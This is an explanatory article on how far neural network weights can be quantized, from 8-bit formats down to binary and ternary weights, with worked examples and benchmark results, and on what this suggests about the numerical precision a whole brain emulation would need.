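# What quantized and binarized neural networks show about the numerical precision a brain emulation would need

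## What does bit precision mean, and why might artificial networks say something about the brain?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, but nobody has yet done it for a human brain. The computing resources it would need depend partly on how finely the software has to record the model's quantities, such as the strength of each connection between two nerve cells. A computer stores a number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, called its bit-width or precision. With b bits it can distinguish at most 2^b values: 2 with one bit, 16 with four, 256 with eight, and about 4.3 billion with thirty-two.

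Researchers can't test different bit-widths on a human brain emulation because none exists, but they can test them on artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers. Engineers usually train these networks with 16- or 32-bit numbers and then quantize them, which means replacing those numbers with coarser ones to save memory and energy. Most networks keep working after this change. That may be some evidence about brains, since artificial networks took their basic design from nerve cells, but its strength depends on what the networks compute and how rounding affects the computation.

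### The weighted sum

An artificial network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small corrections. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input.

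In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) describe how a chip does this. It loads the constant into an accumulator, which holds the running sum, then repeatedly multiplies one weight by one input and adds the product to the sum. These multiply-accumulate steps, together with moving the numbers to and from memory, use most of the energy a network needs to run. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory by a factor of 4 and, by their figures, the computation needed for the multiplications by a factor of 16.

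An "8-bit network" still does its adding at higher precision. The product of two 8-bit integers can reach 127 × 127 = 16,129, and a thousand such products can add up to 16 million, so chips typically give the accumulator 32 bits even when the weights and inputs have 8.

### Integer and floating-point formats

Integer formats space their values evenly. With a range symmetric around zero, INT8 covers the whole numbers from −127 to 127, and INT4 covers those from −7 to 7. Whole numbers can't directly represent a weight of 0.05, so each group of integers has a higher-precision scale factor. Multiplying the integers by this factor approximately recovers the original weights.

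Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent, and the rest (the mantissa) give the digits. For ordinary values the rule is

value = ± (1 + mantissa / 2^M) × 2^(exponent − offset),

where M is the number of mantissa bits and the offset is a fixed constant of the format. In the 8-bit format E4M3, which has 4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits and an offset of 7, an exponent field of 8 and a mantissa field of 2 give (1 + 2/8) × 2^1 = 2.5. Each time the exponent goes up by one, the gap between neighbouring values doubles. Exponent bits buy range, in other words, and mantissa bits buy resolution.

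| Format | Sign + exponent + mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Gap at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00000012 | about 2 × 10^31 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.008 | about 1.3 × 10^36 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 8,192 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 32 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
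| INT8 | integer | 127 | 1 | 1 |
| INT4 | integer | 7 | 1 | 1 |

*Golden Ruler*, a catalogue of number formats (Vasilev, 2026), notes that BF16 is the upper half of an FP32 number. It keeps FP32's whole range but has 16 fewer bits of resolution. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defined the two FP8 formats and recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for the correction signals of training. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. That makes 15 different values, as many as symmetric INT4 has, but they are more closely spaced near zero.

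Scale factors take up bits too. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage per value as the value's own bits plus the scale's bits divided by the number of values that share the scale. In MXFP4, an industry format, 32 FP4 values share one 8-bit scale, which comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4, from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses groups of 16 and comes to 4.5 bits.

### Rounding four weights

The commonest way to turn weights into integers is the uniform quantizer. For b bits it is

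q = round(w / s), with s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

Here w is the original weight, q is the integer the computer stores, and s is the scale factor, which is also the distance between neighbouring allowed values. Multiplying q by s gives the restored weight. The formula for s maps the largest weight in the group to the largest integer. At 4 bits that integer is 7, so for the weights 0.9, −0.31, 0.05 and −0.62 the scale is s = 0.9 / 7 ≈ 0.129.

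| Weight w | w / s | Stored integer q | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.90 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −2.41 | −2 | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −0.62 | −4.82 | −5 | −0.64 | −0.02 |

No weight can be off by more than half a step, about 0.064. The smallest weight has become zero, but a unit never uses one weight alone. Suppose its four inputs are 1, 0.5, 2 and −1. The original weights give a sum of 1.465. The integers give 7 − 1 + 0 + 5 = 11, and 11 × s is about 1.414. The absolute errors of the four products add up to 0.15, but the sum is off by only 0.05 because some errors are positive and others negative. Real units have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and as long as the errors are independent, they cancel further, relative to the total, as the number of inputs grows. Much of networks' tolerance to rounding plausibly comes from this cancellation,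 as does much of the hope that brains share that tolerance.

The format matters as well as the number of bits. In FP4, with 0.9 scaled to the top value of 6, the same four weights become 0.90, −0.30, 0.075 and −0.60, so the small one is not rounded to zero. At 2 bits, the integer formula allows only −0.9, 0 and 0.9. At 1 bit, its divisor is zero, so networks with two-valued weights need another rule.

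A single large value can make the rest of its group inaccurate. If the first weight were 9 instead of 0.9, the step would grow to about 1.29 and the other three weights would all round to zero. One remedy is to choose a smaller s and clip the largest values, which reduces rounding error but adds clipping error. The other is to let fewer values share a scale. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies these effects. Each extra bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the power of the rounding noise to a quarter. Doubling the ratio of a group's largest value to its typical size (its root mean square) cancels the benefit of one bit. In the weights, activations and training signals of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the upper quartile of this ratio was 11.97 with one scale per channel (a long row of values) and 2.96 with one scale per 32 values, so the smaller groups improved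 accuracy by the equivalent of about two bits. With groups of 32, integers usually did better than floating point at 8 bits, but floating point often did better at 4 bits. A claim that some quantity "needs 4 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the format and how many values share a scale.

### Rounding after training, or training with rounded numbers

Engineers have two ways to make a low-bit network. Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished network, with little or no further training, sometimes using a small sample of data to choose the scale factors. Quantization-aware training uses rounded numbers while the network is still learning, so its weights can adjust to the rounding. Nagel and colleagues find post-training quantization sufficient for 8 bits in most cases and recommend quantization-aware training for lower bit-widths. At the same bit-width, accuracy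 can depend heavily on whether the network is trained to adapt to rounding. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, converted MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, to the 4-bit format MXFP4. It labelled 72.14% of test images correctly at full precision, but only 0.25% after direct rounding of weights and activations, which is close to guessing among a thousand labels. A post-training method that corrects for rounding errors raised accuracy to 18.88%, and brief quantization-aware training raised it to 65.41%. MobileNet v2 was the worst case among their image classifiers. The larger ResNet-50 fell from 77.40% to 42.39% with direct rounding, but reached 69.99% with the post-training correction and 74.86% with quantization-aware training.

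### Neurons, synapses and FLOP

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that travels along its output fibre to synapses, its junctions with other cells. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and the synaptic weight is the average size of that change. In the comparison with an artificial network's weighted sum, the synaptic weight corresponds to the network's weight, the membrane voltage to the accumulator and, more loosely, the spike rate to the activation.

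People who estimate the brain's computing power rely on this parallel. They usually multiply the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, needed to model each one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. In the simplest model, each of these takes one FLOP. Because a spike either arrives or does not, the computer only has to add the synaptic weight to the voltage, without multiplying. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for that addition. Allowing for learning and for the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, he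 raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP per second, and he cautions readers not to put much confidence in any of these numbers.

Memory depends on bit-width even more directly. Storing one weight for each of 10^15 synapses takes 4 petabytes at 32 bits per weight and half a petabyte at 4 bits.

### The inference from networks to brains

The argument that low-bit networks make brain emulation cheaper runs as follows.

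1. Trained artificial networks perform nearly as well when their numbers have only a few bits.
2. Brains resemble these networks in the respects that make this possible.
3. So an emulation of a brain needs only a few bits per value.
4. So one may discount estimates of the FLOP per second that an emulation requires.

The first premise has good empirical support, but "a few bits" describes most of the multiplications in such a network, not every number in it. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a language model with 12 billion parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while an identical model trained in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) scored 62.62%. But NVIDIA kept 16% of the network's linear layers (the ones that compute weighted sums) in a 16-bit format, BF16, and many other parts in 16 or 32 bits. Training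 broke down when every linear layer used 4-bit arithmetic.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. One argument for it is that a typical neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so independent errors can cancel out. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter varies from under 10% to over 90% between synapses, according to figures Carlsmith cites, and it would be odd for a brain to depend on the twentieth binary digit of a quantity it transmits so noisily. However, a single number may not be enough to describe a synapse. Its effect unfolds over time and changes with recent activity, and neurons also influence each other through diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts. The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about how much of this a model could leave out.

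That uncertainty weakens the third step even if we accept the second premise, because we still don't know how many values an emulation would need, even if each takes only a few bits. Participants in a workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells. The roadmap's rough computing estimates for those two levels are 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second. Going from 32 bits to 4 reduces memory by a factor of 8 and the computing resources needed for a multiplication by a factor of perhaps 64, both small compared with the ten-million-fold difference between the two estimates.

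A FLOP is one operation at whatever numerical width the hardware uses. Coarser numbers reduce the chip area, energy or time each operation needs, but not the number of operations, so the reduction applies only loosely to estimates in FLOP per second.

### Two things one might want from the computer

"Emulating the brain" can mean two different projects. Task matching is building any system that performs as well as a brain, whatever goes on inside it. This is the target of Carlsmith's estimates. He asks what it takes to run a model that reproduces a generic human brain's performance on tasks, meaning the right outputs for given inputs, and he explicitly leaves out questions such as whether the system would continue a particular person's identity. Functional emulation is building a model of one particular brain that reproduces how that brain responds and behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom's name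 for this is "individual brain emulation": the model's activity resembles the original's more than it resembles any other brain's, and most of the original's memories and skills are still there. (Confusingly, their own "functional brain emulation" is a weaker grade, which asks only for activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep.)

Task matching depends almost entirely on the first premise. If some artificial network can do what a brain does, a low-bit version of it probably can too, and the designers are free to retrain it, add units or change its layout until it does. They need the second premise only to estimate the network's size from the number of synapses.

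Functional emulation depends much more on the second premise. Its builders derive the weights from measurements of a person's brain and then round them, which looks much more like post-training quantization than quantization-aware training. Retraining the rounded model on tasks might restore its competence while making it less like the person it was meant to copy. A good test score wouldn't prove that the emulation matches the person, since two very different people can get the same score on an exam. Recordings of the person's brain activity would be a better training target, if enough of them existed.

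An emulation can't be expected to match the original brain exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until the model and the original diverge. They suggest instead that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, which would make its behavior practically indistinguishable from behavior the original might have shown. For bit-width, this means that the rounding step for a quantity need not be finer than the noise in it. The rule is attractive but probably a little too lenient, because noise varies from spike to spike and averages out over time, whereas the rounding error in a weight is the same at every spike.

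## How many bits can be removed from a network that is already trained?

Engineers can usually round the weights of a trained network from 16 bits to 8 with no measurable loss, and to 4 with a small one. At 3 bits the loss is serious, and at 2 bits most rounding methods ruin the network. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025), an independent comparison, covers this range for Qwen3-14B-Base, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. The results below are for AWQ, a method that scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations before rounding, so that those weights lose less precision. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words.

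| Bits per weight | Perplexity | Average score on six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.38 | 73.7 |
| 8 | 6.39 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 9.95 | 64.9 |
| 2 | about 14 million | 36.9 |

Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 lowers the average score by 1.7 points. Going to 3 bits lowers it by another 7.1, and at 2 bits the model does no better than chance. These tests left the activations at 16 bits. With plain rounding to the nearest allowed value, the decline starts sooner, and the average at 4 bits is 66.6% instead of 72.0%. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also classes 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations as lossless for models trained to reason at length, if the right method is used, though performance dropped more on harder tasks.

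### The size of the rounding noise

The rounding error e lies between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step. If the step is small compared with the spread of the weights, all errors in that range are about equally likely. Their variance is then

(1/s) × ∫ e² de, taken from −s/2 to s/2, = s²/12,

and the typical error is the square root of that, s/√12, or about 0.29 s.

If the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the allowed values run from −3σ to 3σ, the step between values at b bits is 3σ / (2^(b−1) − 1). At 8 bits the step is 3σ/127, and the typical error is 0.7% of σ, the size of a typical weight. At 4 bits the step is 3σ/7 and the error is 12%, and at 3 bits the error is 29%. At 2 bits only −3σ, 0 and 3σ remain, so the error formula no longer applies. About 87% of the weights round to zero, and the typical error is about 80%. Moving the outer two values in to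 ±1.22σ would reduce the error only to 44%.

These figures for 8, 4 and 3 bits leave out the error from clipping the 0.27% of weights that lie beyond 3σ. At 4 bits this error hardly matters. At 8 bits it is larger than the rounding error, so a wider range works better, and limits at 4σ bring the combined error to about 0.9%.

Each bit removed roughly doubles the quantization noise, including between 4 bits and 2, so the sudden drop in performance over that range comes from how the network responds to the noise.

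### Do the errors average out?

People often attribute networks' tolerance of low precision to redundancy. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that larger models tend to withstand 4-bit rounding better and suggests that their redundant parameters absorb the noise. The simplest version of this explanation is that errors cancel within a weighted sum, but the products in the sum can cancel too.

Suppose a unit computes the sum of w_i × x_i over n inputs, and rounding adds an independent error of typical size εσ to each weight, where σ is the typical size of a weight. The error in the sum then has a typical size of εσ√(Σx_i²). If the inputs are random with respect to the weights, about half of the products are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel and the sum has a typical size of only σ√(Σx_i²). The ratio of the error to the sum is therefore about ε, whatever n is. With 4-bit weights,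 such a sum is off by about 12% whether it has ten inputs or ten thousand.

Averaging helps when many inputs push the same way. If every input has size 1 and the same sign as its weight, the sum grows to about 0.8σn, while the error grows only to εσ√n. For 1,000 inputs and 4-bit weights, the relative error is then about 0.5%. Both cases fit one formula,

relative error ≈ ε / (r√n),

where r is the cosine similarity between the weights and the inputs: about 1/√n when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

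Trained units probably fall somewhere in between. Training adjusts a unit's weights to respond to certain patterns. When one of these patterns arrives, many products have the same sign, so the sum is accurate. Otherwise the sum is small and noisy, but that may do little harm. At the last step, a small error changes the model's choice of word only when two candidates are nearly tied. This account is plausible, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish it.

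The 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on each neuron are weaker evidence that brains tolerate errors in synaptic weights than they seem, because tolerance depends on how far the active synapses push in the same direction. In many cortical neurons, excitatory and inhibitory inputs are thought to largely cancel, so errors in the weights would be large relative to the net input.

A network's tolerance for rounding also depends on how it was trained. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) trained a small language model of 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and measured the damage from 4-bit rounding at points during training. After the closing phase, in which training makes ever smaller corrections, the damage was about the same however much text the model had seen. Jumps in the damage coincided with changes in the training procedure.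 A network's size is therefore not enough to determine a safe bit-width, and the same presumably holds for a brain's number of neurons and synapses.

### Correcting one rounding error with the next weight

Plain rounding treats each weight separately. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for the rounded weights that best preserve a layer's output. For a layer with weights W and a sample of inputs X, it tries to minimize the squared difference ‖WX − ŴX‖², where Ŵ contains only allowed values.

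1. Run sample text through the network and record the inputs that reach the layer. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each.
2. Compute H = 2XXᵀ, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and invert it.
3. Round the first weight of each unit to the nearest allowed value.
4. Adjust the unit's remaining weights to offset the error. If w is the weight just rounded and q its position, the adjustment is −(w − round(w)) / [H⁻¹]_qq, multiplied by column q of H⁻¹.
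5. Move on to the next weight, in its adjusted form, until none are left.
6. After finishing a block of layers, send the sample through the rounded block to get the inputs for the next one. Later layers are then fitted to the inputs they will really receive.

Suppose a unit has two weights, both 0.4, that must be rounded to whole numbers, and its two inputs are equally large and have a correlation of 0.9. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0, which makes the unit's output zero. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but then adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second, which becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1. The typical error in the output drops from 100% to 38%. The second weight is further from its original value than under plain rounding (0.6 away instead of 0.4), but the unit's output is closer to the original. If the inputs were uncorrelated, GPTQ would add nothing to the second weight and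 would do no better than plain rounding.

The gain therefore depends on knowing which inputs tend to occur together, which a scan of a brain's synapses alone would not reveal.

OPT-175B, an open language model with 175 billion parameters, has a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, plain rounding raises this to 10.54, which is worse than a 13-billion-parameter model of the same family at full precision, while GPTQ raises it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, perplexity is about 7,300 with plain rounding and 8.68 with GPTQ. Smaller models in the family mostly lost more with GPTQ, but OPT-66B did worse at 3 bits than OPT-30B (14.16 against 10.27), which Frantar and colleagues connect to a large number of dead units in OPT-66B's early layers.

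These results were an advance in 2022, because earlier post-training methods had kept language models of that size accurate only at 8 bits. Image classifiers had reached 4 bits sooner. With AdaRound, a method from 2020, the standard test network ResNet-50 had 75.84% accuracy at 4 bits and 75.14% at 3 bits, compared with 76.13% at full precision.

### Why small groups help

The largest weight in a group sets the quantization step, and small groups usually have a smaller largest weight. For normally distributed weights, the largest is typically about 3.8 standard deviations in a group of 4,096 and about 2.3 in a group of 32. Giving every 32 weights their own scale therefore shrinks the step by about 40%. That improves precision as much as adding 0.7 bits per weight would, while storing the scales takes only 0.25 bits per weight. Real weights include more extreme values than a normal distribution,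 so the benefit is often larger.

Grouping weights matters most at the lowest bit-widths. Frantar and colleagues rounded OPT-175B to 2 bits and got a perplexity of 9.58 with groups of 128 weights and 8.94 with groups of 32, though the smaller groups take about 2.6 bits per weight when the scales are included. The newer and much smaller Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 5,690 at 2 bits with GPTQ, so the OPT result doesn't hold for every network.

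Choosing the scale well also helps. FP4 has no value between 4 and 6. In an example from NVIDIA, a group contains the weights 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the scale maps 40 to 6, 30 falls between 4 and 6, is rounded to 4, and ends up 13% too small when scaled back. If the scale maps 40 to 4, the weights become exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4. Picking the better of these two scales for each group reduced the median squared error in the expert weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's largest open language model, by 16.4%. Another method reduced the weight error further but did not consistently improve the model's test scores, so closeness to the original weights is an imperfect guide to how well the network works, as in the GPTQ example.

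Another way to use few bits is to stop rounding weights one at a time. A vector codebook replaces a short run of weights with the nearest entry in a shared list. At 2 bits per weight, four weights have 8 bits between them, enough to select one of 256 combinations, and the list can concentrate on combinations that actually occur. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compared the approaches at 2 bits on a fixed computing budget. The methods that round single weights after training fell to about 29% on question answering, which is chance level, while a vector codebook kept 63 to 66%. Single-weight rounding with additional training also avoided the collapse, but it trailed the codebook by up to 10.9 points on tests of text generation. The cliff at 2 bits is therefore partly a limit of the usual rounding methods. (Networks that learn from the start with two- or three-valued weights are a separate matter.)

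### Four-bit models in use

Several AI companies now release models with 4-bit weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects only a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek, the expert weights use the 4-bit format FP4 and most other parameters use the 8-bit format FP8. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company used quantization-aware training in the later stages of the model's development. This method keeps a 32-bit master copy of every expert weight. At each step it rounds the copy to FP4, with one scale per 32 weights, computes with the rounded value, and applies the resulting correction to the master copy. The finished model uses only the FP4 values for these weights. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) reports that a later version,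 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uses the same format for its experts.

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) finds much the same pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Both store expert weights in 4 bits and keep more sensitive parts, such as the router, at higher precision. Experts make up most of a model's memory and contain few extreme values, so lowering their precision saves the most memory for the least loss of accuracy.

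NVIDIA sells chips that multiply FP4 numbers directly, starting with its Blackwell generation. Whether FP4 weights speed up computation also depends on the precision of the activations they are multiplied by. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing hardware multiplies an FP4 weight by an FP8 activation at the same peak speed as two FP8 numbers, so the coarser weights save memory but don't speed up the arithmetic.

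The most detailed comparison of a current 4-bit model with its 16-bit original comes from NVIDIA itself. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters. In the 4-bit release, most experts use NVFP4 for both weights and activations, while other parts remain in 8 or 16 bits, for an average of 5.03 bits per weight. The file shrinks from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives these scores, in percent except for the programming olympiad, which awards points:

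| Test | What it measures | BF16 | 4-bit release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | tasks on a command line | 56.4 | 53.9 | −2.5 |
| GDPVal | workplace tasks | 46.7 | 47.9 | +1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | 70.7 | 69.5 | −1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | the same, in several programming languages | 67.7 | 69.1 | +1.4 |
| ProfBench | professional research | 56.0 | 56.4 | +0.4 |
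| PinchBench | work as a coding agent | 90.0 | 89.8 | −0.2 |
| TauBench V3 (average) | customer service with tools | 70.9 | 70.3 | −0.6 |
| BrowseComp | finding facts on the web | 44.4 | 41.4 | −3.0 |
| IOI 2025 | programming olympiad | 570.0 | 564.7 | −5.3 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 87.0 | 87.9 | +0.9 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 44.6 | 43.5 | −1.1 |
| HLE | expert-level questions | 26.7 | 26.1 | −0.6 |
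| CritPt | research-level physics | 3.1 | 3.4 | +0.3 |
| OmniScience accuracy | factual knowledge | 24.1 | 24.6 | +0.5 |
| OmniScience non-hallucination | not making up answers | 78.7 | 75.5 | −3.2 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 81.7 | 82.3 | +0.6 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 65.4 | 65.5 | +0.1 |
| RULER 1M | retrieval from a million tokens | 94.7 | 94.0 | −0.7 |

Ten scores fell and eight rose, and those on percentage scales fell by about half a point on average. Much of that is probably chance, but the three largest changes in the percentage scores were all losses, on web research, command-line work and not making up answers. Repairing software also takes many steps, and there one score fell and the other rose, so it is unclear whether small errors add up over long tasks. NVIDIA also ran the two versions on different releases of its serving software, which may account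 for some of the differences.

Adding bits to a few well-chosen layers seems to matter more than raising the average precision. NVIDIA tested an earlier version of the model at averages between 4.85 and 7.19 bits, and only reasoning over long documents clearly improved with more bits. That score rose from 62.25% to 64.69% at 5.03 bits, when certain layers went from 4 bits to 8, and then levelled off.

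NVIDIA made the release by post-training quantization, but most of the network's linear layers had already used NVFP4 during pre-training, according to NVIDIA's model page, *nemotron 3 ultra 550b a55b*. Its weights had therefore formed under 4-bit rounding. A scanned brain would not have developed under such rounding, so an ordinary 16-bit model like Qwen3-14B is the closer comparison.

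## Can a network work with weights of only two or three values?

A network can work with weights of only two or three values if it is trained with them. When researchers rounded Qwen3-14B to 2 bits after training, the usual methods produced a model that did no better than chance. Networks that compute with two- or three-valued weights throughout training avoid this failure, and some have scored as well as networks with 16- or 32-bit weights. Their general loss in performance is harder to estimate because researchers have compared them with very different full-precision networks.

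### Binary image classifiers

In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) trained image classifiers using only the sign of each weight, +1 or −1, to compute outputs and corrections. Multiplying by +1 or −1 is just adding or subtracting, so the chip needs no multiplier for this step. The corrections went into a high-precision master copy of each weight, as in DeepSeek's 4-bit training.

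Their main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The binary network mislabelled 9.90% of the test images, while the same network with ordinary weights mislabelled 10.64%. Courbariaux and colleagues explain this by treating the rounding as noise that keeps the network from memorizing its training images, and the binary network did fit those images less closely. But there are other ways to add noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the binary network had an error of 1.29% and the ordinary one 1.30%, but an ordinary network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, got down to 1.01%. (A second version of BinaryConnect reached 8.27% on CIFAR-10, but it used the high-precision weights during the test.)

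*Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) then made the activations binary as well. The error on CIFAR-10 was 10.15% in one setup and 11.40% in another.

With both factors limited to +1 and −1, a computer can compare bits instead of multiplying. Let the bit 1 stand for +1 and the bit 0 for −1. The product of a weight and an input is +1 when their bits agree and −1 when they differ, and a logic operation called XNOR outputs 1 exactly when two bits agree. If m of a unit's n pairs agree, the sum of the products is

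m − (n − m) = 2m − n.

For example, the weights 0.9, −0.31, 0.05 and −0.62 have the sign bits 1010, and the inputs 1, 0.5, 2 and −1 have the sign bits 1110. XNOR gives 1011, which contains three ones, so the sum is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

A graphics chip can do this for 32 pairs with three instructions. On one kind of programmable chip, an XNOR gate also takes up only one unit of logic, compared with about 200 for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier. The sum is still an ordinary whole number, so even a fully binary network has an accumulator with more than one bit. With 1,024 inputs, the sum can take 1,025 values, which requires 11 bits.

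### A harder test

CIFAR-10 is an easy test compared with ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. On ImageNet, the early image classifier AlexNet labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly at full precision, but only 27.9% with the fully binary method of 2016.

Both figures come from Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, who closed much of the gap by giving each group of binary weights a scale factor α. They looked for the α and the signs b that minimize the squared difference from the original weights w:

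Σ(wᵢ − αbᵢ)² = Σwᵢ² − 2αΣwᵢbᵢ + α²n.

Only the middle term depends on the signs, and it reduces the error most when each bᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero then gives α = Σ|wᵢ| / n, the mean absolute weight. This rule works for 1 bit, where the formula for uniform quantizers fails. For the four example weights, α is 1.88 / 4 = 0.47, so the restored weights are 0.47, −0.47, 0.47 and −0.47.

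The percentages of test images that each network labelled correctly were:

| Network | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3 | 65.5 | not tested |

AlexNet lost no accuracy with scaled binary weights, but reached only 35.4% with BinaryConnect, which has no scale factor. The better classifiers lost 6 to 9 points with scaled binary weights. AlexNet plausibly had far more capacity to spare, since it has 61 million weights and ResNet-18 has about 12 million. Binary inputs lowered accuracy by another 10 to 13 points, more than binary weights did in either network.

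### Why the signs carry so much

One explanation comes from geometry. A unit's n weights define a direction in n-dimensional space, and replacing them with their signs changes that direction less than one might expect. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

cos θ = Σ|wᵢ| / (√n × √Σwᵢ²).

For many normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute weight is σ√(2/π), so the numerator is close to nσ√(2/π) and the denominator to nσ. The cosine is therefore √(2/π), or about 0.80, an angle of 37°. For the four example weights it is 0.83. Two unrelated directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so directions with a cosine of 0.80 are very close by comparison.

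Anderson and Berg (2017) derived this figure in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* and checked it on a binary network they had trained on CIFAR-10. The angles between the master weights and their signs were close to 37°, though slightly larger in the higher layers.

A cosine of 0.80 is not enough by itself, though. Even with the best scale factor, the typical error in a weight is σ√(1 − 2/π), or about 60% of σ, compared with 12% for 4-bit rounding. For inputs unrelated to the weights, a weighted sum would also be off by about 60% of its typical size, which few networks could tolerate in layer after layer.

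Anderson and Berg found that the sums were much more accurate than this. The sums computed with binary weights correlated strongly with those computed with the master weights in every layer but the first. Shuffling the activations, which removed their patterns, substantially lowered the correlation in these layers, so the binary weights were accurate mainly for inputs that actually occur. Putting the master weights back into all the convolutional layers (the ones that scan the image for local patterns) lowered accuracy by only 3%, and all of that loss came from the first layer.

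The network was already computing with the signs of these master weights as they formed, so it is less surprising that the signs could replace them. There is less evidence from ordinary networks. Rastegari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a trained classifier lost less than 10% in accuracy on ImageNet when the weights in its fully connected layers were reduced to their signs.

The value of 0.80 also depends on the weights being normally distributed. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, keeping only the signs loses more information, because it treats all weights as equal in size. If the sizes are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the cosine is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Neuroscientists often find that synaptic strengths are roughly lognormal. Most neurons are also either excitatory at all their output synapses or inhibitory at all of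 them, so a synapse's sign mostly depends on which cell is sending and gives little information about the individual synapse. Binary networks are therefore weak evidence that an emulation could ignore the sizes of synaptic weights.

### Adding a zero

Ternary weights can also be zero, which lets a unit ignore an input. Three values take log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, used them in a language model called BitNet b1.58. Their rule for a table of weights has three steps:

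1. Compute the mean absolute weight, γ.
2. Divide every weight by γ and round to the nearest whole number.
3. Replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1.

Applied to the four example weights, the rule gives:

| Weight | Divided by 0.47 | Rounded | Ternary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.91 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.31 | −0.66 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.62 | −1.32 | −1 | −1 |

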